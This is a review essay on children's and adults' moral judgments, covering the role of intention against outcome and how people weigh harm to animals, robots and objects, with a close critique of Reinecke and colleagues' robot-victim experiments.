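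But an answer can ignore Sally's intention and still be a moral judgment. The experimenter asked in the present tense whether it is okay to hit the dax, which sounds like a question about how people may treat this animal. Someone who answers "no" is saying that hitting it is wrong, even if Sally is excused because she did it by accident. This would also explain why adults rated the boy's gift of a puppy so highly. They may have been rating the act rather than the boy, since giving a puppy to someone who loves puppies is a good thing to do.

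In *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, Proft and Rakoczy (2019) contrast conventions with morality, where they expect people to pay more attention to the agent's will. In their chess example, an onlooker can fairly object when a player moves the king two squares, even if the player doesn't know the rules, because the objection is to the move and not the player. But people seem able to draw the same distinction about harm, as when a parent tells a toddler "we don't hit the cat" without blaming the toddler for a clumsy swing.

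The cookie story also supports the moral interpretation, since James's crying was generally not enough for children to call Tammy's act "not okay."

The moral interpretation therefore seems somewhat more likely, at least for the children, but the cookie story came from a different experiment with few participants. A more direct test would be a story in which a branch falls on the dax. If children also say this is "not okay", in the same tone, they are probably only reporting that the dax got hurt. If they find the question silly when it is about a branch, they were probably judging what the girl did.

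### Why intention comes to matter more

Even when the question was about the actor, adults relied on intention more than 4- and 5-year-olds did, so part of Piaget's shift still needs explaining. Children might get better at working out what other people think, or at keeping an intention and an outcome in mind together. Cushman and colleagues argued that this can't be the whole explanation, because children need those abilities as much to decide whether somebody is naughty as to decide whether he deserves punishment. If only the abilities improved, both judgments should change together.

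To test this, they told pairs of stories, one about an accidental harm and one about an attempted harm, to 293 children aged 4 to 8 at the Museum of Science in Boston. In one pair, a boy tosses a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while another boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The researchers asked whether each boy was bad and naughty, and whether he deserved punishment. Based on each child's first answer alone, 34% of children called the boy who caused an accident naughty, but 53% would punish him. For the boy who tried to do harm and failed, the figures were 77% and 56%. Like adults, the children gave more weight to outcomes when they decided on punishment than when they judged naughtiness. This difference was absent at age 4, appeared at 5 and grew until 8.

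The order of the questions also affected whether children wanted to punish. When they were first asked whether the boy who caused the accident was naughty, 30% wanted to punish him, compared with 52% when they were asked about punishment first. The order made little difference to whether they called him naughty. Cushman and colleagues concluded that young children first blame whoever caused the harm, and later acquire a separate idea of wrongness, based on what people intend and believe, that limits how much they punish. Adults still judge partly by the harm caused, and punish a reckless driver who hits a person more than an equally reckless one who hits a tree.

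The children's ages also fit this account. Differences in naughtiness judgments could statistically explain 98% of the link between age and milder punishment of accidents, while punishment judgments explained only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness judgments. But the researchers compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time, so they did not directly observe one kind of judgment changing before the other.

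A simpler explanation is that young children lose track of what the actor meant to do, or assume that anyone who has an accident was careless. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, in *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, tested both possibilities with the dax and puppy stories. In the first experiment, with 75 participants, interviewers asked what the actor had tried to do just before the moral questions, and corrected wrong answers. In the second, with 99 new participants, interviewers also explained that the actor had been careful, for example that Sally held the dax carefully so she wouldn't hurt it.

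With the reminders, even the 4- and 5-year-olds judged accidental harm more acceptable than attempted harm, which makes it less likely that children of this age were just guessing in the earlier study. When children were also told whether the actor had been careful, they based punishment on intention as much as adults did from the age of 5 or 6. Some of the remaining outcome-based judgments came from confusion. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the 4- and 5-year-olds who punished by outcome got the actor's intention wrong when the interviewer asked again right afterwards. In the second, when asked about the actor's care, 4- to 6-year-olds answered about a third of the time that the actor had been careless, although the interviewer had just said the opposite.

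But neither change explains why intention matters more to older people, because both had about the same effect at every age. The results also don't fit well with the account by Cushman and colleagues, who would expect intention to affect judgments of wrongness before it affects judgments of punishment. In the follow-up, children's judgments of punishment became adult-like before their judgments of whether the actor was good or bad. Nobes and colleagues mention that this could be due to the rating scales, since the one for good and bad had an easy middle option, "okay", and the one for trouble did not.

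Children also find some excuses harder to follow than others. Proft and Rakoczy told 5- and 7-year-olds and adults about a girl who ruins her grandmother's flowers with the wrong fertilizer. In one version she trips and knocks the fertilizer off a shelf, and in another she uses it deliberately but is mistaken about what is in the box. Adults excused both equally, while children took more account of her tripping than of her false belief. To excuse the mistaken girl, a child has to work out from her belief that she didn't mean to ruin the flowers, and then decide how bad her action was. Children could do each step when an experimenter asked them to, so they seem to understand the excuse but don't always think of it unprompted. The boy who brings a tarantula is also wrong about what is in a box, which may be another reason children in that experiment paid so little attention to his intention.

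*Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (2019) reports that children tend to consider intention at a younger age in experiments that show people or puppets in action than in experiments that rely on stories. By age 3, children prefer to help someone who tried and failed to help over someone who tried and failed to do harm. Children who watch the attempt can see a grasp, a slip or a surprised face, whereas in a story they have to remember what the narrator said about the person's wishes.

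In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that young children may differ from adults more in their priorities than in their abilities, because children expect people to take care not to cause harm. Outcomes still affect adults' judgments. People aged about 60 to 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do, and more readily attribute them to negligence. Adults who are busy with a second task can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly. These findings cast doubt on Piaget's view that children replace one way of judging with another.

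### What to ask about a robot

Reinecke and colleagues asked about both the push and Matt. When Drew is a robot, a child may judge the push and Matt differently even if Matt pushes Drew on purpose, because Matt and the child may disagree about whether Drew can feel.

If Matt pushes the robot Drew to hurt it, but the child thinks that Drew feels nothing, the child sees an attempted harm, like Anne's attempt to hit the dax. The child could then say that the push is okay but that Matt is naughty. If Matt instead thinks Drew is just a machine, but the child thinks that Drew feels pain, the push is like the gift of the tarantula, because in the child's view Matt acts on a false belief. The child could then say that the push is not okay but excuse Matt.

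A harsh judgment of Matt is therefore weak evidence that a child thinks the robot can feel. The same goes for adults, who can dislike a person for an act they don't consider wrong. In a 2011 study described by Kupfer and colleagues, participants thought a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness had a worse character than one who asked for a cash bonus, although they judged neither request to be wrong. People might likewise think badly of someone who kicks a robot, even if they don't think the kick is wrong.

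Judgments about the push are better evidence, but people may call it "not okay" simply because it looks like violence. In a 2012 experiment that Cushman and colleagues mention, adults showed physical signs of aversion when they hit a plastic baby doll against a table, though they meant no harm and the doll felt nothing. Pushing a robot may arouse a similar reaction. Researchers can check for this by also asking what the robot feels. They can make judgments of Matt easier to interpret by telling the child what he believed.

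## How children rank animals, robots and objects

Most people accept that at least some animals can feel. If children judge harm by the victim's feelings, they should be most concerned about the animals they think feel the most. Animals also differ in how beautiful, dangerous and useful they are, so researchers can check whether children's concern follows one of those qualities instead.

### Which animal to save first

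*How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza, 2021) tested 241 children aged 6 to 10 at primary schools in Lancashire, England, and 152 adults online. Participants saw pictures of a human and 18 animals, ranging from a dog and a dolphin to a jellyfish and a worm. They rated each on seven dimensions, including intelligence and sentience, which the researchers measured as the capacity for pain. To keep the task short, the researchers had each child rate only the human and nine of the animals.

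Participants then imagined that all 19 had a fatal disease and that there was medicine, but they could help only one at a time. They ordered the pictures from the one they would help first to the one they would help last.

The table shows how closely the average ratings of the 18 animals matched their typical place in that order. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. With so few animals, a correlation between about −0.47 and 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

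| Rating | Ages 6–8 | Ages 8–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to oneself | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Beauty | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Intelligence | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Physical abilities, such as flying | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Capacity for pain | −0.03 | −0.34 | 0.69 |
| Good taste as food | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Harmfulness | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

Adults prioritized animals they thought could feel more pain, as the experience account predicts, but children did not. Even the adults' result is ambiguous, because they also considered those animals the most like themselves.

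The researchers also built a statistical model for each age group to test which ratings predicted the order when considered together. Beauty and similarity mattered at every age, harmlessness only for the younger children, and taste only for the older children and adults. Intelligence made an animal seem similar at every age, along with harmlessness for the younger children, beauty for the older children, and the capacity for pain for adults. Eighteen animals are very few for models this complicated, so the simple correlations are more trustworthy.

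The question about pain may not have measured how much children think animals can feel. This matters because it would be a serious problem for the experience account if children really ignored what animals feel. The experimenter asked how much pain the animal would feel if someone hit or kicked it really hard, or stepped on it. Children thought that larger animals would feel less, and the correlation between their pain ratings and body size was −0.78. Those ratings are sensible, since a blow that crushes a bee would hardly bother an elephant, and they don't mean that the children thought bees have a greater capacity to feel than elephants do. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza acknowledge that their wording may have encouraged children to think about size, and suggest that questions about emotions might give different results.

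The medicine task also gave children little reason to think about pain, because every animal they didn't treat would die, whether or not it was sensitive to kicks. A child who cared a lot about not hurting animals could still give the medicine to the butterfly because it is pretty.

### What a choice between lives measures

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults in the United States to choose which of two sinking boats to save. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100, and nobody on board could swim. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide.

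When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among the adults, 85% saved the person and 8% saved the dog. With one person against 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. Children favoured one person over one pig by 57% to 18%, but the adults' preference was stronger, at 93% to 3%.

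A preference for the fuller boat, which some children might have had, doesn't explain the choices between one person and one dog. The pattern also remained when the researchers left out children who had saved ten plates over one person. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do. The answers were similar, so the children weren't just saying which animals they liked.

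These choices measure priority, meaning how much one life counts when saving it means losing another. The researchers varied the numbers to estimate how many dogs a participant considered equal to one person. They preferred this method to asking children how much they care about each creature, because a child can claim to care a lot about everything. But priority is different from moral standing. A woman who would save one stranger over 100 dogs may still think kicking a dog is very wrong because of what it does to the dog.

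Wilks and colleagues also asked children and adults how much people, dogs and pigs can feel physical pain, and how much they can feel sad and scared. Children and adults gave similar answers and agreed fairly closely about how smart each creature is, but they made very different choices. This suggests that the weight people give to human lives changes as they grow up, even when their beliefs about who can feel stay the same.

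The researchers then compared participants of similar ages. The size of the gap participants saw between human and animal feelings did not significantly predict either children's or adults' choices, but the perceived gap in intelligence did. If the capacity to feel drove priority, participants who saw a larger gap in feelings should have favoured humans more. Children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans less.

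*Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do* (Paruzel-Czachura et al., 2024), a study in Poland, found a similar result for feelings. The researchers used Lego figures to show 170 children aged 6 to 9 a runaway train that would hit either humans or animals. Children again favoured humans less than adults did. Their choices had almost no relationship with how much they thought the animals could feel, how intelligent they thought the animals were, or how much contact they had with them, so all three explanations are less convincing. Children and adults both favoured humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs, so biological closeness to humans doesn't guarantee an animal priority.

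Both studies measured feelings on a short scale from "not at all" to "a lot". If most children think that dogs feel a lot, their answers differ too little to predict much, even if feelings matter to them. The results therefore count against the idea that differences in perceived experience explain who gets saved, but they don't show that a child would save a dog that could feel nothing.

### Whom children care about

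Researchers can also let children say they care about as many things as they like. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) gave each of 151 children aged 4 to 10 a mat with three nested circles and 24 pictures of people, animals, plants and objects. Children put a picture in the inner circle if they really cared about what it showed, in the middle circle if they cared a little, and in the outer circle if they didn't care at all.

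Younger children made more all-or-nothing choices. Older children were less likely to say they didn't care at all about something, but they did not care more overall. Children generally cared more about humans than about other living things, and this gap was wider among older children. Wilks and colleagues found no such change between the ages of 5 and 9. But the pictures on the mat included family and a best friend, while the people on the sinking boats were strangers, so the two tasks may have measured different kinds of concern for humans.

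At every age, children cared more about animals that Neldner and colleagues had classed as high in sentience, such as dolphins, than about those classed as low, such as beetles. The researchers did not ask the children what the animals feel, so this result does not clearly support the experience account. As Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza point out, the children may instead have preferred animals that resemble humans.

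Children also cared more about objects, such as shoes, than about villains, such as bullies. This is harder to explain by the capacity to feel, because the children presumably knew that bullies, unlike shoes, can feel. They may have taken "care" to mean "like", and Neldner and colleagues acknowledge that younger children may have sorted the pictures partly by familiarity or liking. But if the answers do reflect moral concern, a victim's bad behaviour can outweigh its capacity to feel.

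The researchers also gave each child six stickers and a chance to donate some to other children. Those who cared more about humans, not counting villains, gave slightly more, even after the researchers took age into account. This is some evidence that the circles measured more than liking. Caring about other living things did not predict donations, but the stickers were for children, so we can't tell from this whether placing a dog in the inner circle reflected moral concern.

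### A box over a robot

In *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects*, Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) studied how children aged 4 to 10 reacted when someone placed a box over living things, robots and inanimate objects. The children treated robots as deserving less moral concern than living things but more than objects.

Older children were more accepting of harm to objects and animal-shaped robots than younger children were. Children's concern for living things and humanoid robots did not change with age.

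Putting a box over a robot needn't damage it, so children are less likely to have been thinking about the robot's cost. A box wouldn't cause a dog much pain either, although it might frighten the dog. If experience explains the ranking, children must have thought about fear or discomfort, and credited robots with less of it than dogs but more than objects. This is possible, but we can't tell from the ranking alone what they thought a robot under a box would feel.

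A general loss of belief in robot feelings doesn't easily explain the changes with age either. If older children had realised that machines don't feel, they should have become less concerned about humanoid robots as well. They may still have thought that humanoid robots feel something, or they may have disliked seeing anyone mistreat a thing shaped like a person. The robots dated from 2019 or earlier, so children who have grown up with talking machines might respond differently.

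The ranking also depends on the kind of mistreatment. According to Wilks and colleagues, the children in this study thought it equally wrong to physically harm a dog and a child, but worse to give away a child than a dog. Both can suffer when given away, but families do sometimes find a new home for a dog, so the children may have been judging by what they knew to be acceptable rather than by comparing the suffering. Their view of physical harm also shows that it would be a mistake to treat the choices between boats as judgments of cruelty, since children can rank a dog and a child equally for one purpose and not for another.

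Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, studied preschoolers' judgments of humans and robots in road accidents. A vehicle was heading towards one or more characters, and the child could press a switch to divert it towards others. Children made these decisions separately for humans and for robots, so they never had to choose between saving a human and saving a robot. They knew how the characters had behaved before, and after each decision they rated how appropriate it was.

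Children rated saving an immoral human as more appropriate than saving an immoral robot, but they rated saving moral humans and moral robots similarly. In another experiment, where the characters had followed or broken conventions such as waiting in line, 36 children also rated saving humans and robots similarly. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so the children may not have treated morality and convention differently.

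Zeng and colleagues suggest that children presume humans have greater moral standing than robots, and link this to beliefs about who can suffer. But if the ratings depended only on those beliefs, well-behaved humans should also have had an advantage over well-behaved robots. Perhaps they did, but the ratings were too close to the top of the scale to show it. The choices and ratings don't show how much the children thought the human or robot characters could feel.

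### Other reasons to care

Whether something is alive could explain why children in the study by Sommer and colleagues ranked living things above robots, but not why they ranked robots above objects, since neither is alive. Children may think that robots feel a little, or they may respond to robots' resemblance to people and animals. Neldner and colleagues found that older children cared more about trees than younger children did, and less about plates. Unless children increasingly believe that trees have feelings, they seem to care about whether something is alive as well as whether it can feel.

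Whether the victim is human is a stronger competing explanation, at least for adults' judgments. In their dilemmas about people and monkeys, Caviola and colleagues told participants that every individual could feel emotions and pain equally, regardless of intelligence. If only the capacity to feel mattered, participants would have had no reason to favour a person over a monkey.

The researchers scored the choices from −1 (saving the person) to +1 (saving the monkey), with 0 for "can't decide". When the person and the monkey were both clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. When neither was clever, adults averaged −0.58 and children 0.03. So adults tended to favour the human even though both had the same feelings in the story. Some adults may not have believed that a monkey feels as much as a person, so their choices could still have reflected beliefs about experience.

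The youngest children in Lancashire tended to place harmful animals lower in the order for medicine, though the correlation fell just short of statistical significance and the tendency had disappeared by ages 8 to 10. Younger children may fear for their own safety, or they may think a dangerous animal is bad. These reasons are distinct, since a shark is dangerous but not wicked, and a bully who cuts in line poses little danger. Researchers who want to know whether children would protect a threatening robot need to test the robot's capacity for harm separately from its choices.

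Being food for humans doesn't reliably raise or lower an animal's place in children's rankings. The older children and adults in Lancashire gave some priority to animals they considered good to eat, perhaps because they valued them as food. But Neldner and colleagues found that children cared more about pets than about food animals, and Wilks and colleagues found that participants valued dogs more than pigs. Children may also not think of a farm animal as food. The University of Exeter describes a study in which children were equally likely to class pigs as pets or food, while older people more often classed farm animals as food. Luke McGuire, one of the researchers, suggests that attitudes to animals change during adolescence, which would fit the large gap that Wilks and colleagues found between adults and children as old as 9.

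In a 2018 study by Hussar and Harris that Caviola and colleagues describe, most children thought physical violence against animals was worse than hurting another child, possibly because they saw animals as less able to protect themselves. Children who think this way could still care about suffering, but they would not rank victims only by how much each can feel.

The youngest children's choices in Lancashire were most clearly related to an animal's beauty, but a pretty animal may also seem gentler, or it may be easier to imagine it being hurt. To test whether beauty matters by itself, researchers would have to change an animal's appearance and keep everything else the same. This is even harder with robots, because a more humanlike face can change both how appealing a robot looks and how much people think it feels.

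## Children's and adults' judgments of harm to a boy, a robot and a toy bear

Animals differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why children care more about some than others. Reinecke and colleagues reduced this problem in their story about Matt and Drew by changing only what Drew is. Participants also said how much Drew could think and feel. The researchers ran three experiments with a total of 415 children and one with 156 adults. Together, these are the most direct test in children of whether people judge harm to a robot by whether it can feel.

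### The stories and the scales

The experimenter showed a cartoon and introduced the victim with a line such as "This is Drew. He's a robot." Participants then heard two stories. In one, Matt pushes Drew onto the ground. In the other, a character calls Drew a mean name, which might upset him but can't damage him physically.

After each story, participants said whether the act hurt Drew, whether the wrongdoer meant to do it, and whether the wrongdoer should get in trouble. The researchers scored "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 for "a teeny bit", 2 for "a little bit" or 3 for "a lot".

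In a separate part of the interview, participants rated Drew's mind on the same scale. Four questions were about agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and four were about experience (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). All eight capacities came from the 2007 survey that first separated these two dimensions.

The toy bear was a comparison for the robot. Children often treat toys as characters, so they might attribute feelings to anything with a face and a name. If they treated the robot no differently from the bear, their answers would be little evidence of how they see robots in particular.

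In Experiment 1, 116 children aged 4 to 13 each judged one randomly chosen version of Drew, so none of them had to compare a robot with a boy. In Experiment 2, 156 adults in the United States did the same task online.

### How much it hurt

The table gives the average ratings.

| Who rated what | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
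| Children: how much it hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: how much it hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children thought the robot could plan and remember about as well as the boy, but could feel less. They also thought the robot was hurt a little less, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Children distinguished between the boy, the robot and the toy bear by how much each was hurt, but their yes-or-no answers about whether each was hurt did not differ.

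Adults thought the robot could feel almost nothing and was hurt no more than the bear. They rated the robot's hurt 1.64 points lower than children did, but the boy's hurt only 0.51 points lower. Little of the gap for the robot can therefore be explained by the possibility that adults are just more sparing with high ratings.

Agency and experience usually go together. A boy has plenty of both and a toy bear has neither, so comparing them can't show whether agency or experience makes people think the boy is hurt more. The adults thought the robot had much more agency than the bear but about the same experience. They didn't think the robot was hurt more than the bear, which suggests that agency doesn't make a victim seem easier to hurt.

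The researchers also checked this with a regression, which estimates how much one rating tends to change when another rises by one unit and the rest stay the same. That estimate is called a coefficient. For adults' ratings of hurt, the coefficient for experience was 0.77. If these are points on the scale, then of two adults who credited Drew with equal agency, one who rated his experience a point higher would typically rate the hurt about three quarters of a point higher. The coefficient for agency was −0.14, close enough to zero that it could be due to chance.

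The large experience coefficient isn't very surprising. Hurting someone usually means making them feel bad, so people who think Drew can't feel could hardly say the push hurt him, unless they meant it damaged him. The result shows that adults use the word "hurt" consistently, but not that they think hurting Drew is wrong.

*Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2021), a conference paper on the first three experiments, gives the corresponding figures for children. The coefficient for experience was 0.75, the same as the paper reports for adults, but the coefficient for agency was 0.43. Children who thought Drew was better at planning and remembering also thought he was hurt more, however much they thought he could feel. Perhaps they reasoned that an insult hurts only someone who can understand and remember it, but that doesn't explain why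 adults didn't reason the same way.

### Whether it was okay

Experiment 1 included too few children of some ages to study how answers change with age, so for Experiment 3, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 148 children more evenly across the ages of 5 to 10. Each child judged all three victims. The experimenter asked whether the act was okay, and how okay or not okay it was, instead of whether it hurt Drew. To keep the interview short, the researchers asked about only two aspects of agency (telling right from wrong and self-control) and two of experience (hunger and fear).

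Children thought it was more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, but the average difference was only 0.31 points, compared with 1.14 points between the bear and the boy. Even the youngest group in the 2021 analysis, the 4- to 6-year-olds, judged mistreating the robot to be slightly more acceptable than mistreating the boy.

Older children rated the robot's experience further below the boy's than younger children did, and the coefficient for this change with age was −0.34. The robot's agency ratings also declined with age, but less steeply (−0.22). So children seem to lose confidence in what a robot can feel faster than in what it can do, which moves them towards the adult view that a robot can plan but not suffer.

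Judgments of the mistreatment changed in the same direction. Compared with the boy's case, older children thought it more acceptable to mistreat the robot (−0.10) and wanted less punishment for whoever did it (−0.13). These changes were statistically significant but much smaller than the change in attributed experience.

Experience was also a better predictor than agency of how wrong children thought the act was, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13. Children who rated Drew's experience a point higher typically rated the act about a quarter of a point worse. Even a child who thought Drew feels a lot would be expected to rate the act only about 0.7 points worse than a child who thought he feels nothing, on a scale that goes up to 3. Most of the variation in children's ratings must therefore come from something else, or from randomness in how they answer.

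The advantage of experience over agency is also less certain than it looks from the two coefficients, because their plausible ranges overlap (0.15 to 0.32 for experience and 0.05 to 0.20 for agency). In the 2021 paper, the simple correlations with children's verdicts were almost equal, at 0.52 for experience and 0.48 for agency.

The calculation also seems to combine verdicts about all three victims. A boy has more experience than a toy bear, but he is also human and alive. If children object more to pushing a boy because he is human, their objections will be stronger for victims they think can feel more, even if no child considers what Drew feels. Reinecke and colleagues describe adjusting for the type of victim only in their last experiment. We would learn more by looking at the robot alone and checking whether the children who thought it could feel hungry and afraid objected most to pushing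 it.

The price of robots can't fully explain why children call pushing one "not okay". In 2021, Reinecke and colleagues reported much the same results for calling the robot a mean name, which doesn't damage it. Children may still object to name-calling because it is rude, whether or not anyone minds.

### Sharing tokens with a boy, a robot and a rock

A child can say that pushing a robot is wrong without giving anything up. In Experiment 4, Reinecke and colleagues therefore tested whether children would give something up to act on a moral concern. They draw a similar distinction between people who say they care about climate change and people who actually reduce their emissions.

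Each of 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens and could keep them to exchange for a prize or give some away. The children decided separately how many to give to a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock, and rated the mind of each.

The researchers expected children to give the most tokens to the boy, fewer to the robot, and the fewest to the bear and the rock. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two significant differences: children gave more to the boy than to the rock, and more to the robot than to the rock. Children did not reliably give more to the boy than to the robot or the bear. Some children gave tokens to the rock.

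Older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock, relative to the boy, than younger children did. Children also gave more to recipients they credited with more of a mind, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the recipient was a boy, robot, bear or rock. The link therefore does not arise only because children preferred the boy and credited him with more of a mind. Each extra point of attributed mind went with only about a tenth of a token more. The coefficients for experience (0.12) and agency (0.11) were nearly the same, so the experiment provides no evidence that experience matters more than agency for sharing.

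Sharing may also not measure the same thing as objecting to a push. A child may think that nobody should hurt a robot but see no point in giving it a token, because it has no use for a prize. Another child may share with a robot out of a habit of being fair. Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, found that children returned a robot's favours about as much as another child's. Other research that Reinecke and colleagues cite suggests that generosity towards robots depends on how likable and useful they seem. All the children in the token experiment made their choices in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous to every recipient, including the rock.

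### Wanting punishment when nobody suffered

Adults in Experiment 2 rated the robot as hurt 1.51 points less than the boy, but they rated the trouble its attacker deserved only 0.37 points lower than for the boy's attacker. This is a problem for the experience account if it is meant to explain punishment as well as judgments of the act.

Reinecke and colleagues emphasize that adults wanted less punishment when the victim was a robot, which they see as consistent with adults' denial that robots can feel. They also report that differences in how intentional adults thought the harm was don't seem to explain the result. Both points are fair, but the difference in punishment is about a quarter of the difference in hurt, so something other than suffering must account for most of the punishment.

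The wrongdoer's intention may partly explain adults' punishment ratings, since many people want to punish attempted harm. But if intention were the only reason, adults should have wanted the same punishment whether the victim was the boy or the bear, and their ratings were 0.93 points lower for the bear. Although they thought the robot and the bear felt equally little and were hurt equally little, they were apparently harsher on the robot's attacker than on the bear's. The researchers don't report a direct test of this difference.

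People may have judged harm to the robot and the toy bear differently because a robot costs more. The difference could also be because adults thought the robot had much more agency. Or perhaps a boy who attacks a humanoid robot seems to be practising violence on something like a person, while pushing over a teddy bear is probably just play.

Studies of adults watching videos of robot abuse give some support to the idea that the attacker's character matters. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot being physically mistreated. How human the robot seemed determined whether participants gave it moral consideration at all, and their moral outlook affected how they reasoned about it. Participants low in what the researchers call progressivism tended to judge the abuser's character, while those high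 in it thought more about future consequences. A person can give either kind of reason without believing that the robot suffers.

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), one participant said that the spider robot "is not real and has no feelings" but that the video was still a bit sad to watch. Other viewers expressed disgust at the people who mistreated a four-legged robot. Such reactions might lead someone to want punishment even if they were sure the robot felt nothing. But feeling sad about a robot is different from wanting its attacker to get in trouble, and Yang and colleagues measured anger and social distance rather than punishment.

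Children's punishment ratings are also hard to interpret. In Experiment 1, they averaged 2.58 when the victim was the boy, 2.43 for the robot and 1.56 for the bear. Children may have thought the robot mattered nearly as much as the boy, but adults also wanted almost as much punishment for the robot's attacker as for the boy's, even though they didn't think the robot could feel.

### Whether the children were pretending

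Children in Experiment 1 rated the toy bear's hurt at 2.04, slightly above "a little bit". Probably few seven-year-olds really think a toy bear suffers when someone pushes it over. Reinecke and colleagues (2021) suggest that the children may have been pretending, as people do when they read picture books about talking bears. If so, they may have been pretending about the robot too.

Make-believe could inflate a few ratings, but the more serious problem is that it could make attributed experience predict moral verdicts even if no child believes that the robot feels anything. Suppose that children who enjoy make-believe go along with the story in every answer, saying that the robot gets hungry, that it was scared, and that pushing it was not okay, while other children refuse to play along and give low ratings throughout. The two kinds of ratings will then be correlated. If children also play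 along less as they grow older, both ratings will decline with age, as they did in Experiment 3.

The researchers' first reply was that children gave a similar pattern of answers about the boy, and they obviously weren't pretending that boys have feelings. This is not very convincing, because a child at a tea party can sincerely offer a cup to her brother and then pretend to offer one to her doll in the same tone of voice.

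The second reply from Reinecke and colleagues was Experiment 4, which used real tokens because these should make children think about what they really believe. A child who is only pretending that a rock has feelings should keep the tokens. Some children gave tokens to the rock, so the experiment did not settle the matter, as the researchers acknowledge. Children can also use real things when they pretend, such as a real biscuit on a doll's plate. The researchers remain open to the idea that younger children sincerely believe robots have minds and moral standing, partly because other studies have found that young children attribute minds to machines and care about a wide range of things.

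Interviews about real devices may give children less encouragement to pretend. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of the voice assistant Alexa, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot called Nao, each doing what it normally does. Although there was no victim with a boy's name, younger children still attributed more experience to all three than older children did, so the decline with age doesn't depend on a cartoon story. The average rating fell by about 0.2 points per year of age on a scale from 0 to 3, and it fell fastest for Nao.

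But children gave Nao much lower ratings for experience, averaging 0.83 compared with 1.75 for the robot called Drew, although the two groups of children had nearly the same average age. The researchers asked about partly different feelings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the difference is what we would expect if a story about a robot with a name and an enemy leads children to play along. Flanagan and colleagues also warn that a young child who answers yes to a question about a machine may not believe that answer.

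In Experiment 4, the experience that children attributed to the robot, relative to the boy, fell more steeply with age (−0.32) than it did for the bear (−0.21) or the rock (−0.18). If older children were just less willing to pretend, we might expect ratings for the bear to fall as much as those for the robot, since a toy bear is a more obvious thing to play pretend with. Perhaps children also learn something specific about robots. However, ratings for the rock probably start low and have less room to fall.

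Children may believe and pretend at the same time. *The robot that stayed* (2025), about children and families who lived with a social robot, describes research on school-age children who recognize that robots are machines but still keep up some form of belief or pretend play. If a child thinks in both ways, there may be no clear answer to whether she thinks the robot was hurt. Researchers could at least ask her whether Drew was hurt "for real" or "just in the story".

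### A stable rule with changing beliefs

Adults and young children disagree about how much pushing a robot over hurts it, and older children are somewhat more tolerant of the push than younger ones. The simplest explanation is that people of all ages think it is wrong to hurt things that can feel, but as they grow up they gradually stop believing that robots can feel.

Several findings fit this explanation. Attributed experience was related to ratings of hurt about as closely in children as in adults. Older children attributed less experience to robots and objected less to mistreating them. If moral judgments depend on attributed experience and agency as the coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13 suggest, then the declines of 0.34 and 0.22 in these attributions should make mistreating the robot seem about 0.11 points more acceptable, which is close to the actual change of 0.10. Reinecke and colleagues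 don't report this calculation, and it assumes that all the coefficients are in the same units and that beliefs cause moral judgments. But it suggests that a change in beliefs would be large enough to explain the change in moral judgments.

The explanation remains unproved because the researchers measured children's beliefs but did not change them. Beliefs and judgments could change together without the beliefs causing the judgments. Children might come to see robots as tools, stop caring about them, and only then deny that they have feelings. Or they might learn at school that robots are machines and conclude separately that machines don't feel and that it is fine to push them.

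The rule people use to judge harm could also change with age. In the study of sinking boats, children and adults agreed about what people, dogs and pigs can feel, but adults gave much more priority to human lives. If people put more weight on being human as they grow up, they will object less to mistreating a robot even if they still attribute as much experience to it. Agency was related to children's ratings of hurt but not to adults', so children and adults seem to differ in at least one part of how they judge harm.

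The clearest check would be to compare the verdicts of younger and older children who attribute the same amount of experience to the robot. Experiment 3 collected the necessary data, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Adults can't be included because Experiment 2 asked them only about hurt, intention and punishment, not whether the push was okay.

In the interviews about real devices, children attributed more experience to Nao than to the Roomba (0.83 compared with 0.35), but thought it about equally wrong to hit or yell at either (1.92 compared with 1.84). These results are compatible with a weak influence of experience, though not with the idea that only experience matters. With a coefficient as small as 0.24, a difference of about half a point in experience should change the judgment of wrongness by only about 0.12 points, which would be easy to miss.

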